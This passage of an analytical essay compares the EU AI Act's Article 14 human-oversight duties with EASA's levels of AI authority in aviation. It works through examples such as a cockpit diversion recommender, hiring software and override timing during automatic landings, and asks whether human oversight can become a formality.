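| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Seeing or changing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice faults | Seeing |
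| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on a machine's output | Neither, as it concerns their own habits |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Seeing |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Changing |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Changing |

Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants and recommends five. The recruiter must be able to interpret the ranking and ignore it. But the provider doesn't have to show her how close the sixth applicant came, or let her give experience more weight than exam results. If she distrusts the ranking, she may have to read all 200 applications herself.

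Article 14 therefore guarantees that she can refuse the software's solution, and "override" implies that she can substitute her own. It doesn't guarantee a choice of solutions or a way to set constraints or weights. A provider could offer adjustable weights as a means of intervening, but clause (e) lists a stop button as an alternative to intervening, so the button alone would probably satisfy the clause.

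These duties fall on the provider and apply only "as appropriate and proportionate" to the system. The provider can build the oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For example, the provider of hiring software could add a screen for comparing applicants, or tell employers to have a recruiter reread a sample of the rejected applications.

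The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

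### When Article 14 applies, and to what

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the new dates are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The wording of Article 14 didn't change.

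Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. For AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, so an employer could keep using an old one for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

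Article 14 doesn't apply directly to one group of products, which includes cars and aircraft. Instead, the Act amends the laws that govern them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists these laws. When EU regulators write new rules under them for AI safety components, they must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account". The Digital Omnibus added this instruction to seven more articles of the main aviation law. Aviation authorities keep their powers of approval and enforcement, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

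Taking a requirement into account is weaker than complying with it, so regulators can presumably adapt Article 14 where it fits badly. For example, an aircraft in flight can't just halt when someone presses a stop button. A driverless car in Europe would come under the resulting vehicle rules and any national rules on remote staff. The Omnibus also moved machinery, including many robots, into the same group as cars and aircraft, and directed the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules.

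The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as having a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it only assists the user or improves performance. Software that finds an airport for a burning aircraft would presumably qualify, but software that finds the cheapest diversion might not, even if a pilot later relied on it in an emergency.

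### How EASA divides authority

EASA's most detailed guidance is the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It isn't binding, but manufacturers can use it to prepare for approval. EASA starts from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions of automation and adds authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. "User" in the table means the pilot, controller or other person working with the system.

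| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers and analyses information | Full | A display that detects nearby traffic |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose what to do | Full | An assistant that recommends a diversion |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts, but the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | An assistant that prepares the aircraft for landing |
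| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Acts alone, but the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited | One operator supervising many drones |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Acts with no user involved | None | A fully autonomous flight |

EASA grades a system by the highest level it can reach, and the grade doesn't change during a flight. A system that only gives advice in normal conditions but takes over in an emergency would therefore have to meet the requirements for taking over.

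At Level 2A, a user has "full authority" if she can always override the system's decisions, even if she has few options. In one of EASA's examples, a system decides to continue an automatic landing, and the pilot can abandon it and climb away. She would have full authority even if she couldn't tell the system to use another runway.

At Level 2B, the system and the user divide the work and can redistribute it during the flight. For example, the system might control an aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot controls its attitude and trim. The pilot then doesn't use the throttles, because EASA doesn't allow the system and the pilot to have the same task at once.

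EASA developed this scheme further in November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the first proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and doesn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in use.

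In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and was open for comment until 12 August. The draft considers operations in which the user is elsewhere or there is no user. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA didn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

### What pilots should learn from an explanation

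From Level 1B upwards, EASA wants systems to explain their results well enough for users to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. An explanation might include the system's goal, its data sources, and the factors it used and their weights. Users should also be able to ask for more detail, and the system should inform them about unsafe operating conditions in time to respond.

This is a better aim than making people trust the system. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, explanations that revealed what the agent was unsure about helped people reject bad plans. EASA acknowledges that a warning about a malfunction won't increase trust. But it also suggests matching the amount of detail to users' trust in the system, since those who trust it might accept less detail. That could be risky, because people who trust a system too much are especially likely to miss its mistakes.

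The timing of an explanation depends on how urgent the situation is. A system that can lower the landing gear should notify the crew before doing so, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a long explanation may not be useful until afterwards.

EASA asks for less on alternatives. A Level 1B assistant may show only some of the possible options, or even suggest a single radio frequency for the pilot to confirm or amend. At Level 2B, however, the system should detect when the user's strategy could be better, propose one or more alternatives, give its reasons and accept a refusal. It should also compare the alternatives on measures such as time, workload and distance flown, and be able to act on the user's own arguments.

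Users with only partial authority therefore have the strongest claim to see alternatives. This partly makes sense, because a virtual co-pilot has to negotiate and an adviser does not. But the pilots studied by Layton and colleagues had full authority over their routes, and a finished recommendation still affected which risks they noticed.

### A diversion adviser under both sets of rules

Suppose a manufacturer builds a machine-learning version of NASA's airport recommender for the cockpit, and it recommends Cheyenne for a sick passenger. The recommender would be a Level 1B system. Article 14 wouldn't apply to it directly, but the table shows what the article would require if it did.

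| Does the pilot have to be able to... | Article 14 | EASA, Level 1B |
|---|---|---|
| See why the system chose Cheyenne? | Yes, well enough to interpret the recommendation | Yes, well enough to judge the recommendation |
| See how much each factor counted? | Not specifically | EASA suggests it as part of an explanation |
| See how Denver compares? | No | No |
| Reject Cheyenne? | Yes | Yes |
| Change the weights? | No | No |
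| Get the explanation in time to use it? | Not specifically | Yes |

A version that showed the factors and weights for Cheyenne, without sliders or other airports, could probably satisfy both sets of rules. A pilot who knew that the road to the trauma centre was closed could reject the recommendation, but she would have to find another airport without the system's help.

At Level 2B, she could tell the system about the road, and it should then propose another airport. EASA could ask Level 1B advisory systems to show at least one genuinely different airport without requiring them to hold a conversation. This would be a small addition, because a planner that ranks airports has already found the alternatives.

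### Whether oversight is a formality

An overseer can have every ability listed in Article 14 and still approve whatever the machine produces. Suppose a benefits office gives a caseworker 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she has time to check only 48. She can still override any of the other 192, but she has no good basis for deciding when to do so.

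According to HumanXAI (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink argues in her analysis of Article 14 that evidence suggests human oversight is much less effective than it sounds, partly because of people's cognitive limits and their tendency to over-rely on machines. The air traffic controllers in the MUFASA experiment, who accepted more of the computer's advice when traffic was busy, may be an example of this over-reliance. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

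The Act partly addresses the objection, since it requires oversight to be effective and clause (b) covers over-reliance. But the caseworker may know about over-reliance and still have only two minutes per case. A limit on the number of cases per day would help more, and a provider could specify one as a measure for the deployer to implement. Since Article 14 sets no minimum review time, much will depend on the unfinished technical standards and on how strictly authorities interpret "effectively".

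The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that regulators shouldn't give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work at its current stage of development. This directly challenges Level 2B. The association also wants AI systems to be transparent, but the extra information wouldn't give pilots more time to decide. If a pilot had to approve a new manoeuvre every few seconds, she would be responsible for decisions she didn't have time to examine. The association's position is more convincing for a diversion, where the crew usually has several minutes.

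In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. The 2024 guidance also has a design objective for decisions that require a cross-check. The system must ask the user for confirmation and leave her enough time to intervene, given how much information she has to absorb and how critical the action is.

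That is the right requirement, but how much time is enough varies widely. Inside Unmanned Systems describes another of EASA's examples, an automatic taxiing system that the crew can override or disconnect at any moment. An aircraft on the ground can stop while the crew decides what to do, but an airliner 100 feet above the runway, descending at about 740 feet a minute, will touch down in about eight seconds.

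A manufacturer could test whether eight seconds is enough by running simulated landings in which the system sometimes continues when it shouldn't. If most pilots failed to climb away in time, the override would not give them real authority over the landing, and the system would need to warn them earlier or abandon the landing by itself.
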